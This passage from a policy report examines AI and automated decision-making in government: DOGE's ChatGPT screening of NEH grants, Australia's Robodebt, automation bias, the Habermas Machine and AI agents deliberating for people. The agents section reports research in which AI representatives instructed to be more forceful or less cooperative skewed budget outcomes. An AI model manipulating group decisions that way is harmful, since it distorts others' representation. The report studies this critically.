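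The government argued that the whole case belonged in that court. This is probably its best argument for an appeal, because in 2025 the Supreme Court temporarily blocked a ruling that had set aside terminations of medical research grants, and the deciding justice took much the same view. McMahon said that case was different because it rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, while hers rested on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of authority.

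It is unclear whether the government has appealed, or how many grantees have received their money. The American Council of Learned Societies has appealed McMahon's 2025 dismissal of its claims over NEH offices and programmes that the administration closed. The appeal court scheduled arguments for 29 May 2026.

### How much was the AI's fault?

Unlike ChatGPT, the NEH's panels read the full application, including its plan of work, and judged it by published criteria. They also had several people read each application, so members could correct a colleague who misunderstood a project, and they left written comments that staff, the Council and the applicant could examine.

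Different panels often disagree about the same proposal. Their task also differed from DOGE's, since they chose projects to fund and DOGE chose grants to cancel. Still, each of their advantages would have helped with a case like the Boston Pops recordings, where almost anyone who read the application would have seen that the link to diversity was spurious.

An agency could give an AI system most of these advantages by supplying the full application and a definition of DEI, using several different models, and asking for reasons before the verdict. That would probably have saved the Boston Pops grant, but not the Colfax documentary. ChatGPT classified the documentary as related to DEI, Fox agreed and McDonald disagreed. The film's subject was not in dispute, so a more accurate reader couldn't have settled the matter. The jury theorem doesn't apply until someone decides what would make an answer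 correct.

DOGE also didn't need AI to do most of this. At two minutes each, one person could read 1,160 short descriptions in about 39 hours, or a week's work. Fox's keyword search had already picked out many of the subjects he objected to. Officials marked only 1,057 of the cancelled grants as related to DEI. They cancelled several hundred others, roughly a quarter of the total, because they dated from the Biden years.

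We can also change one part of the story at a time:

- If McDonald had freely chosen to use the same prompt and cancel the same grants, the objection about DOGE's authority would disappear, but the terminations would still have violated the Constitution.
- If DOGE had asked ChatGPT a neutral question, such as whether each grantee had filed the required reports, the problems of speech and discrimination would largely disappear, but DOGE would still have had no power to cancel anything.
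- If DOGE had used a perfect model with the same question, it would have cancelled fewer grants by mistake and the rest just as unlawfully.

Most of the failure therefore came from the question and from who was asking it. ChatGPT sped up the work and added some absurd mistakes. It also filled a column with reasons, which made it look as if someone had considered each grant. Other agencies should worry most about that last effect, because when plausible reasons are easy to generate, a supervisor like McDonald has more trouble telling whether anyone has reviewed the case.

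### AI and the public record in rulemaking

Federal agencies are also starting to use AI to write regulations. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini, and that its chief lawyer had told staff he wanted "good enough" rules rather than perfect ones. Unlike DOGE at the NEH, the department has legal authority to make these decisions. The dispute is over how much it must tell the public about the AI's part in them.

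An agency that wants to make a rule usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones. Courts have also required agencies to disclose the studies and data they rely on, so that people can challenge them, but agencies can generally keep internal drafts and staff discussions private. If Gemini only drafts wording that officials then check, its output looks like an ordinary draft. If an agency relies on Gemini to estimate a rule's costs or summarise thousands of comments, the prompts and answers look more like a method the public needs to see to criticise the result.

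The NEH case shows how easily such use can stay hidden. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the terminations, and none of them revealed the use of ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. People commenting on a proposed rule have no judge to order a fuller record for them, so unless the agency discloses its use of AI, they may not know to ask about it.

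## Australia after Robodebt: who answers for an automated decision

Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, replaced case-by-case checks by individual officials, not a committee. This report includes it because it harmed so many people that a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, investigated who was responsible, and Australians have argued about the rules for automated decisions ever since. Robodebt ran for more than four years under several ministers, and responsibility was harder to trace than in the US humanities case, where a court could trace the cancellations to two men and their spreadsheet.

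### A year's pay divided by 26

Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, bases many of them on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually showed only a yearly total from each employer. When the records didn't match, an official used to investigate, often by asking the employer for payslips. From 2015 Centrelink began asking the recipient to explain the difference instead. If the person didn't reply, or no longer had payslips from years before, Centrelink spread the yearly total evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as what the person had actually earned in each one. Without the manual checks it could start up to 20,000 reviews a week, about as many as it used to carry out in a year.

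Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (these rates are invented). Tom earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. He then loses his job and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that he earns nothing.

| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight on the benefit | A$0 | 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 |
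| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | 500 − 0.5 × 900 = A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay is steady, but people usually claim unemployment benefit because their pay has just changed.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of them. Two mothers told the royal commission about sons who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

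The scheme was unlawful because a person owes a welfare debt only if they received more than they were entitled to, and entitlement depended on what they earned in each fortnight, which an average doesn't show. Centrelink also expected recipients to disprove their debts, although the government needed evidence of a debt first. In November 2019, the government conceded that average income was not enough to establish a debt, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken.

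The program's arithmetic was correct, and it would have produced the same debt for Tom on every run, so testing it for noise would have found none.

### Who had to explain it

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the royal commission and reported in July 2023. She called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Most of her findings concern what people did or failed to do. Officials in the social services department had advised in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 left this advice out. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister, allowed cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the advice no longer applied. Morrison rejects the finding. Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department behind the scheme, did nothing of substance when she received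 information that showed it was illegal.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had checked suspected debts by hand, warned Campbell in 2017 that the system was raising debts people didn't owe. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that income averaging couldn't establish a debt. The government didn't appeal the rulings, but it kept using the method. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so a successful appeal helped hardly anyone except the person who brought it.

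Ministers and senior officials didn't have to explain themselves until years later, though several could have stopped the scheme at any time. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times, but it couldn't penalise those who had left. Taxpayers funded most of the compensation, including A$112 million in the 2021 settlement and a further A$475 million that the government agreed to in September 2025.

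### A decision that nobody made

A person can usually appeal only against a "decision", and Australian courts have doubted whether a computer can make one. In 2014 the tax office told a Mr Pintarich, who owed more than A$1 million in tax and interest, that a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, would settle the debt. He paid, but the office later demanded more interest. An official had typed some details into a template and hadn't seen the finished letter before it went out.

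In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court held by two to one that nobody had decided to waive the interest. The majority thought a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and the official had never considered waiving anything. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented because he thought the legal idea of a decision had to change now that so many decisions are automated, and that agencies shouldn't be able to disown their own letters.

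Under the ruling, an agency can disown a promise generated by its computer, and a person refused automatically may have no decision to appeal against. The ruling may prove narrower than critics fear, since no statute had authorised the use of a computer to waive interest.

Parliament often avoids the question of who made an automated decision by legislating that an authorised program's output counts as the decision of a named official. Social security law had such a provision before Robodebt began, so the head of the department was formally the decision-maker. The provision gave little protection, because naming someone as the decision-maker doesn't make that person look at the decision.

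A bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, went further. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the version before Parliament in July 2026 allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations". The bill's explanatory memorandum defined these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming "a state of mind". The law would therefore treat a computer as capable of the mental process that the judges in *Pintarich* had looked for and not found. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a university research centre, objected to automating evaluative judgements and warned of "hidden limitations" on internal and external review.

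### The federal rules in December 2026

Holmes recommended that the government consider one consistent legal framework for automation in its services. She also said that people should have a clear way to seek review, agencies should explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The government accepted the recommendation and consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025. It is still working on the framework, so for now the rules come from several places. In July 2026, the government listed the framework among its *AI Consumer safety priorities*, and the legal scholar Henry Fraser noted that the royal commission had recommended the same thing three years earlier.

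| Question | Current position | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| What may an agency automate? | It depends on the statute for each programme | No general test |
| Must it tell people? | From 10 December 2026, its privacy policy must describe significant automated decisions | No notice to the individual |
| Must it give reasons? | People can request written reasons for many decisions | No general duty to explain how the program reached its result |
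| Can people challenge the result? | Often, through internal review, a tribunal or a court | No general right to have a person decide |
| Who oversees the system? | Mainly the Ombudsman, the Information Commissioner and Parliament | The Ombudsman can recommend changes but not order them |

The privacy duty is the main new rule, and it covers a wide range of programs. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that it applies if a program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one. A spreadsheet formula can count. The duty still applies when an official approves the result, if the official relies heavily on the program's score or recommendation. But the agency only has to state in its privacy policy the kinds of information and decisions involved.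 Tom could learn from the policy that Centrelink used a program, but not that the program had divided his pay by 26.

A separate duty to publish information under freedom of information law has produced little openness so far. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, iTnews reports. Only four disclosed that they automate decisions, and none published its policy on automation. Officials are also wary of the expert scrutiny that Holmes wanted. In its submission to the regulator, *Office of the Australian Information Commissioner’s Consultation on Part 13* (2026), the Attorney-General’s Department warns that publishing technical details or algorithms may raise concerns about intellectual property, national security and fraud.

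The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells departments that Senate committees checking new bills will ask whether a program would exercise discretion, and whether it might "fetter" that discretion by applying fixed criteria to cases that a person should judge on their merits. Louisiana's cut-off for parole hearings raises the same concern.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would fill many of the gaps. It would require agencies to assess risks before automating, explain decisions to the people affected and let a human override high-risk systems, according to a summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). The bill would also create a public register and give the Ombudsman audit powers, but private members' bills rarely become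 law in Australia.

Without waiting for a framework, the employment department confirmed in October 2026 that it would resume some of the harshest automated penalties for jobseekers (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden computer system and failures to apply social security policy properly. The department says it is making the necessary IT changes.

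Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and laws that include safeguards. The EU's top court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a token human signature may not be enough. In 2025 the court added, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, that giving someone a complex description of an algorithm doesn't count as explaining the result. The EU AI Act also sets requirements, including effective human oversight, for high-risk systems, among them many that decide who gets public benefits. Those requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them for such uses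 until 2 December 2027.

### An aged care tool that nobody could overrule

In November 2025 the Australian government made its Integrated Assessment Tool compulsory for deciding how much home support older people receive. A trained assessor visits the person and enters answers, and the tool assigns a funding level. The change removed the assessor's power to override the result, even for someone whose health had got worse and whom the tool had placed on a lower level than before.

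By July 2026 people had made 834 requests for internal review, iTnews reports. Aged Care Guide gives outcomes for some of them: officials upheld 92 classifications and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of those they ruled on. Another 215 people withdrew, and 102 requests had no legal standing. The tool's overall error rate must be lower than 59% if people with good cases were more likely to request a review, but nobody knows by how much. The government had not trialled the algorithm before introducing it.

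In July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, and in August it backed a motion to abolish the tool, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026). Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says the government's late fix covers only results that are "clearly incorrect".

### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Restoring an override helps only if people use it well, and there is a good deal of evidence that they often don't. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and two colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a usually reliable computer aid. When the aid failed to report certain events, the students using it noticed only 59% of them, compared with 97% for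 students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although their other instruments showed it was wrong.

Experience helps people resist wrong suggestions from AI, but not enough. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

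However, public officials may not defer to computers more than to people. In three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants didn't follow an algorithm's advice any more than the same advice from a human expert. They could still follow wrong advice from either source.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 paper. He argued that most of these policies give people a task they can't do reliably. Worse, in his view, the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or contested tool, because the agency can assure critics that a person will always check. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame that person. Green proposed requiring agencies to show, before they use a tool, that it is suitable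 and that their form of oversight works, and then to submit the plan to public review.

The best counterevidence comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and staff didn't know about it. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and found that staff had been less likely to follow the wrong ones, even when departing from the score needed a supervisor's approval.

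Hotline staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. The few bail judges who outperformed an algorithm also seem to have used information it lacked. A reviewer who sees only the program's output, or a summary of the file it used, has much less information. The timing of the advice also matters. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide first, request the advice or wait for it than when they got it immediately with an explanation. They also liked these procedures less, which may be why few offices use them.

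Reviewers also need time. Spending ten minutes on each of 20,000 cases a week would occupy about 90 full-time officials, and an agency that automates to reduce staffing is unlikely to hire that many reviewers.

Even a careful reviewer who corrects 40% of a tool's mistakes can make a good tool worse by wrongly overturning 3% of its correct results.

| Per 10,000 cases | Tool wrong in 20% of cases | Tool wrong in 5% of cases |
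|---|---|---|
| Mistakes before review | 2,000 | 500 |
| Mistakes the reviewer corrects | 800 | 200 |
| Mistakes the reviewer adds | 240 | 285 |
| Mistakes after review | 1,440 | 585 |

This reviewer reduces errors only if the tool is wrong in more than about 7% of cases. But that calculation counts all mistakes equally, and leaving a frail person without help may be much worse than giving someone too much. A law can allow for this by letting reviewers override in one direction only. For example, the Senate's aged care bill would let assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*.

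Green and his critics would both want the Australian government to find out how often assessors improve on the tool. The government could do this by recording every override and having a second assessor, who hasn't seen the tool's result, assess a random sample of the same people.

### Many hands

Committees also make it hard to say who is to blame for a decision, because so many officials contribute to it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. A member of a nine-person panel that voted 8–1 can truthfully say that her vote made no difference. With an automated system, responsibility is instead spread among the vendor that builds it, the agency that buys it and the official who signs the results.

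| | Committee | Vendor, agency and reviewing official |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged this case? | Every member who voted | Perhaps nobody, since the vendor and agency set the rules beforehand |
| Where are the reasons? | In a joint statement or the members' own | In the program's output, or the official's account of it |
| What happens to disagreement? | Members can record a dissent beside the decision | Warnings stay in emails, test reports and contracts |
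| Who can correct a mistake? | The committee can reconsider the case | The official may change one result, but not the system |

Many committees don't match the middle column, since they meet in private and publish no votes. But in a committee at its best, all the members have considered the same case and have had to answer one another. In the other arrangement, the vendor may never see a case, the agency may not understand the program, and the official may have no say in either. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an official a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

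*Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in 17 interviews about AI in British local government, mainly in services for children with special educational needs. One interviewee described councils as "at the mercy of vendors", who might not respond promptly to requests for changes. Others said that staff were secretly pasting confidential case notes into ChatGPT. In those cases, the council may not know that its staff are using an AI system it has to answer for.

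Responsibility can disappear without an outside vendor, as it did in Robodebt. Nobody had to answer its dissenters in public, the way an appeal court's majority answers a dissenting judge, because Taylor's warning was an email and Carney's rulings were unpublished. An agency could answer dissent publicly by publishing serious internal objections to a system along with its own replies. It could also name one official who must approve the whole system and has the power to switch it off. The teams of AI agents described earlier behaved more safely under a similar arrangement.

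### Could AI make government easier to scrutinise?

Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that automation could strengthen accountability rather than threaten it. Modern agencies were hard to follow long before AI. In his example, a US agency recently took three years to change one number in an air pollution standard, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page preamble. Few citizens or judges can check work on that scale. An AI system could search the whole record, put technical passages into plain language and identify the assumptions the result depends on.

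Caputo would add three rules. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, versions and test results. An update that in effect changed the rule a system applies would require a new public procedure. Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its system properly, rather than because of its expertise, as they once did.

Robodebt gives this idea some support. The averaging rule was explicit, so anyone who had it could have tested it on Tom's case, which is harder to do with the habits of a thousand officials. A program that compared tribunal rulings could also have detected that members kept rejecting averaged debts, even though each ruling went only to the parties. With a dossier, someone would have had to write down what the scheme did and who had approved it.

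An audit of accuracy might still have missed the main fault, which was that the law didn't allow averaged earnings as proof of a debt. Auditors would have had to check that separately. Ministers could have understood the scheme, but Cabinet lacked one piece of legal advice because the people who had it didn't pass it on. An AI system that reads the official record can't restore a document that officials have left out. Overseers who use the same model as the agency will also tend to miss the same mistakes. Caputo's proposal would therefore work best if the overseers chose their own tools and had a legal right to the agency's full files, including any advice it would rather withhold.

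## AI that combines people's views: the Habermas Machine and generative social choice

In the cases so far, a program took over some of the judging. AI can also leave the judging to people and only combine their opinions, for instance by searching for a text that many of them can accept.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-tested system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people debating rationally under ideal conditions would come to agree. The system consists of two language models and a voting rule.

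1. About five people receive a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each privately writes an opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. The other model, which learned from earlier participants' ratings, predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the leading statements.
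5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately criticises the winner. The machine drafts new statements that take the critiques into account, and the group votes again. Finally, the participants choose between the winners of the two votes.

The machine therefore runs a simulated election before each real one. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a follow-up from the same team, reports that the simulated election did the most to make people endorse the statements. The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. If the majorities form a cycle, as in the example of the three liver patients, the larger majorities override the smaller ones. The method also keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

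### The 2024 experiments

Tessler and colleagues tested the machine on 5,734 people in the UK. In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 six-person groups acted as mediator and wrote a rival statement. The mediators were trained and promised a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

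This is a modest lead over amateurs, and the test covered only first drafts, because the groups did not criticise the mediators' statements. The machine wrote longer statements (126 words against 105), and length affected the ratings, but participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

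Using the machine also brought people's opinions closer together. Agreement, measured as the share of a group on one side minus the share on the other, rose by about eight points on average. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60 points (80 − 20). If the fifth person joins the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such change in every five groups. In the first of three large samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

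Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not rise, so seeing other people's views was not enough. But these participants never talked to one another, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine works better than a conversation. Opinions converged similarly in the rounds that human mediators won, which suggests that the procedure may matter more than the AI.

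To see how the machine treated minorities, the researchers used software to place each text on a line between the two sides of the question. On a scale where the majority's opinions average 0 and the minority's average 100, the machine's first statements fell at 29, exactly in proportion to the minority's average share of the divided groups, which was 29%. After the critiques, the revised statements fell at 36, which gave the minority extra weight. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%.

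Finally, 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity, class and region met in an online citizens' assembly for three one-hour sessions in 2023. They saw four statements at each stage, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which reuses the data. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier asylum from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant sign that slanted statements caused such shifts. But every group used the machine, so nobody knows how far opinions would have moved without it. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that real assemblies usually include.

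No independent team appears to have published a replication of the main experiment, and its result, which comes from Britain, may not hold elsewhere. *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues, 2025), a different kind of experiment, found that discussion with an AI increased empathy across cultures among Americans but not among Latin Americans.

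### One street, four statements

The Habermas Machine produces one statement for the whole group. A group that wants several statements showing the range of its opinions needs a different rule. Suppose nine residents disagree about closing a shopping street to cars. Four want it closed, two want it closed at weekends, and three are traders who want it open. They give four statements these scores out of 10.

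| Statement | Each of the four closers | Each of the two weekenders | Each of the three traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Close the street to cars | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| B. Close it, except for deliveries | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| C. Close it at weekends only | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| D. Keep it open | 0 | 2 | 9 |

If majorities decide between each pair of statements, C comes first, beating A and B by 5–4 and D by 6–3. A council that asked for the top three would get C, B and A, in that order. The traders are a third of the group, but they score none of these three statements above 3.

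A proportional rule gives each third of the residents one statement, and in this example it sends the council A, D and B. It first picks A, the statement with the strongest support from any three residents. The closers score A at 10, so the rule assigns three of them to it and sets them aside. Among the remaining six, the three traders have the strongest shared preference, so they get D. The last three, one closer and the two weekenders, get B, which suits them best because none of them scores it below 8.

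The better list depends on how the council will use it. To decide what to do with the street, the council needs a single winner, and C is a reasonable compromise. If it wants to know what residents think, the majority's list is misleading because it leaves out the traders' views.

### Generative social choice

Fish, Gölz and colleagues, in *Generative Social Choice*, apply this proportional rule to every statement that anyone could write. Nobody can score them all, so a language model has to answer two kinds of query:

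- **Discriminative query:** how highly would this person score this statement?
- **Generative query:** for these people and a number r, which possible statement would get the highest score from its r-th most satisfied reader?

With r = 3, the generative query does what the rule did for the street, finding the statement whose third-keenest supporter is as keen as possible. If r is the size of the whole group, the model searches for a statement everyone can tolerate, while if r is 1, the statement only has to delight one person.

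Fish and colleagues prove that the process meets a standard they call balanced justified representation. Suppose the process produces three statements. If at least a third of the participants would all score some possible statement 9 or higher, then at least one of those participants must be assigned a statement she scores 9 or higher. The same holds for any other score and any number of statements, with the fraction changing to match (a quarter for four statements, for example).

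The proof starts from the moment when the process first assigns a member of such a group to a statement. Until then the whole group was still waiting, so the process could have chosen the group's favoured statement, which enough people score at 9 or more. Because the process always chooses the statement that does best by this test, everyone it assigns at that moment, including the group's member, must score their statement at 9 or more.

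The guarantee protects only one member of the group for certain, and it assumes that the model answers every query perfectly. If the model misread the traders' complaints about weekday deliveries as support for a weekend closure, it would swap their scores for C and D. From the same four statements, the process would then pick A and then C twice, leaving out D. Each step would be correct, but the traders would again have nothing they score above 3.

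Fish and colleagues therefore tested the queries separately from the proof, and found that the model accurately predicted people's ratings of new statements. They point out that better models will make the guarantee more reliable without changing the mathematics. Large groups are harder, because a generative query has to include everyone's opinions. They prove that smaller queries can't provide the same guarantee in a practical number of steps unless opinions follow limited patterns. If they do, random samples of participants are enough with high probability.

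In the pilot, 100 US residents wrote about abortion policy, and the process turned their views into five statements. The researchers then surveyed 100 new people and matched each statement to 20 of them. Of the new people, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is impressive for such a divisive subject, though it is easier to satisfy people with five statements than with one, and participants did not have to agree on what the law should be.

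### Virtual democracy at a food charity

Virtual democracy is the older idea of predicting how people would decide individual cases. Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, describes a system that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues built in 2019 for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Whenever someone donates surplus food, the charity must choose which organisation gets it.

Eight recipients, six donors, six volunteers and three employees took part in the design. Each compared pairs of organisations, and from these choices a statistical model learned how much that person cared about each feature. Suppose a volunteer's model gives an organisation 0.5 points for every week since its last donation and subtracts 0.25 for every mile of driving. A shelter four miles away that has waited six weeks scores 3 − 1 = 2. A pantry two miles away that has waited three weeks scores 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. People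 aren't perfectly consistent, so the model adds random variation to each score. With the amount of variation Procaccia uses, a one-point lead means the volunteer would choose the shelter 84% of the time.

For each donation, the models rank the organisations, and the Borda count, a points system like the one in the liver example, combines the rankings. Procaccia explains that this rule copes well with prediction errors, because random mistakes are unlikely to reverse the order of two organisations whose true totals are far apart. The rule doesn't protect against a mistake that all the models make, for instance because none of them has data showing that a pantry's freezer has broken.

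The system makes recommendations, which a person at the charity can use or ignore. Lee's team reported that it improved the distribution of food and made the procedure seem fairer to participants. One participant said it was "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk" working it out alone. The charity also couldn't have assembled 23 people for every donation.

### Agents that argue for people

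*Habermolt* (2026) points out that the Habermas Machine saves time for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested such representatives with 746 Americans. Each person took part in three processes, each of which divided a budget among four AI safety priorities.

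| Process | What happens | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person debates with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | An AI agent interviews the person, then debates with other agents on their behalf | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One model interviews the person and writes the budget alone | 6.1 |

On a longer questionnaire, the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. On the ten-point scale in the table, they closed only about half. Even in the direct discussion, people talked only to AI agents. Asked whether they would rather send an agent or debate with other people, participants were evenly split.

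In almost 6,000 further debates with simulated people, agents moved the budget closer to their own side's wishes if their instructions told them to write more or cooperate less. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 had more influence, and those that ran on Mistral Large had less. Forceful speakers have an advantage in human meetings too, but with agents, anyone who learns which instructions work can gain that advantage by changing one line. In total, 80% of the participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

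### Who chooses the rule?

The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg responded to the Habermas Machine in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. Pearce, in *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, quotes their reminder that different procedures can produce "very different collective choices from the same inputs". The street example shows how easily this happens:

- If the statement with the most first choices wins, the council gets A.
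- If the highest average score wins, it gets B, with 6.4 against 6.0 for A and 5.9 for C.
- If majorities decide between pairs, it gets C.

An organiser who knew the residents' opinions could therefore pick one of three outcomes by choosing the rule. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Cohen and Kugelberg also suspect that people trust the machine because they misunderstand such design choices and think it more objective than it is.

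*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* presents the explicit rule as an advantage because anyone can inspect it and designers can change it to give minorities more weight. Human chairs also influence outcomes, usually without a written rule. But a written rule is a safeguard only if the organisers publish it and commit to it before they see the opinions. They could also run several rules on the same opinions and report where the winners differ.

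The rule can only choose among the drafts the model writes, so if none says to keep the street open, D can't win under any rule. The Habermas Machine's designers did nothing to vary the drafts beyond preventing exact duplicates. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the idea of democracy built into the design. Some critics reject the design's aim altogether. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant debate to be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

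Participants can exploit the rule too. If the four closers falsely rank the statements B, A, D, C, they create a circle: B beats D by 6–3, D beats C by 7–2, and C beats B by 5–4. The Schulze method overrides the smallest of these majorities, so B, which the closers prefer, wins instead of C. The closers would need to know the others' views and coordinate their votes, which is difficult when everyone writes in private. But people who use the system repeatedly might learn how, and nobody has tested it on a decision with real stakes.

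### Predictions and consent

Even when a model correctly predicts that someone would accept a proposal, that person hasn't accepted it. She might have changed her mind on reading it, or refused because nobody had asked her. The Habermas Machine uses predictions only to select the statements that people then vote on. Virtual democracy relies on predictions more, since it uses models' predicted votes on cases that the people they represent never see.

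In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue against using language models in formal democratic decisions. They argue that people who have unequal power and disagree deeply about values need fair and transparent procedures to settle their conflicts, and that taking part is valuable in itself. They are more hopeful about using the models in informal public life, to help citizens find information and hold leaders to account.

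Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that a group has no single will independent of how it is measured, so a better model can't discover one. They compare a machine's summary to a compass because it can still help people see where they agree, but they warn against treating it as a binding decision. The Habermas Machine's designers agree that its statements are proposals, which people should be free to reject.

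Elected politicians also vote on people's behalf without asking them about each case, but voters choose them and can remove them. A public body that used predicted votes would need an equivalent safeguard, such as letting people see how their model had voted, correct it, and withdraw it. Corrections would also help people whose preferences language models predict less accurately, who may include those who write in non-standard English. A voting rule that weighs every predicted ballot equally can't make up for inaccurate predictions.

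### Talking to one another

Pearce, a former labour organiser, worries that people who argue through a machine lose practice in working with others. Union members who work out a position together learn to disagree, compromise and persuade one another, skills they can use elsewhere. A person who types 65 words to a program gets little of this practice. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that treating technology as the cure for deliberation's problems makes deliberation less political and distracts from criticism of citizens' assemblies themselves.

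The designers accept that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy, but reply that it also removes social pressure. Participants in their experiments often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and almost never felt pushed towards one. The benefits of a live debate go only to those in the room, so a method that could include thousands of people might still be fairer to everyone else the decision affects.

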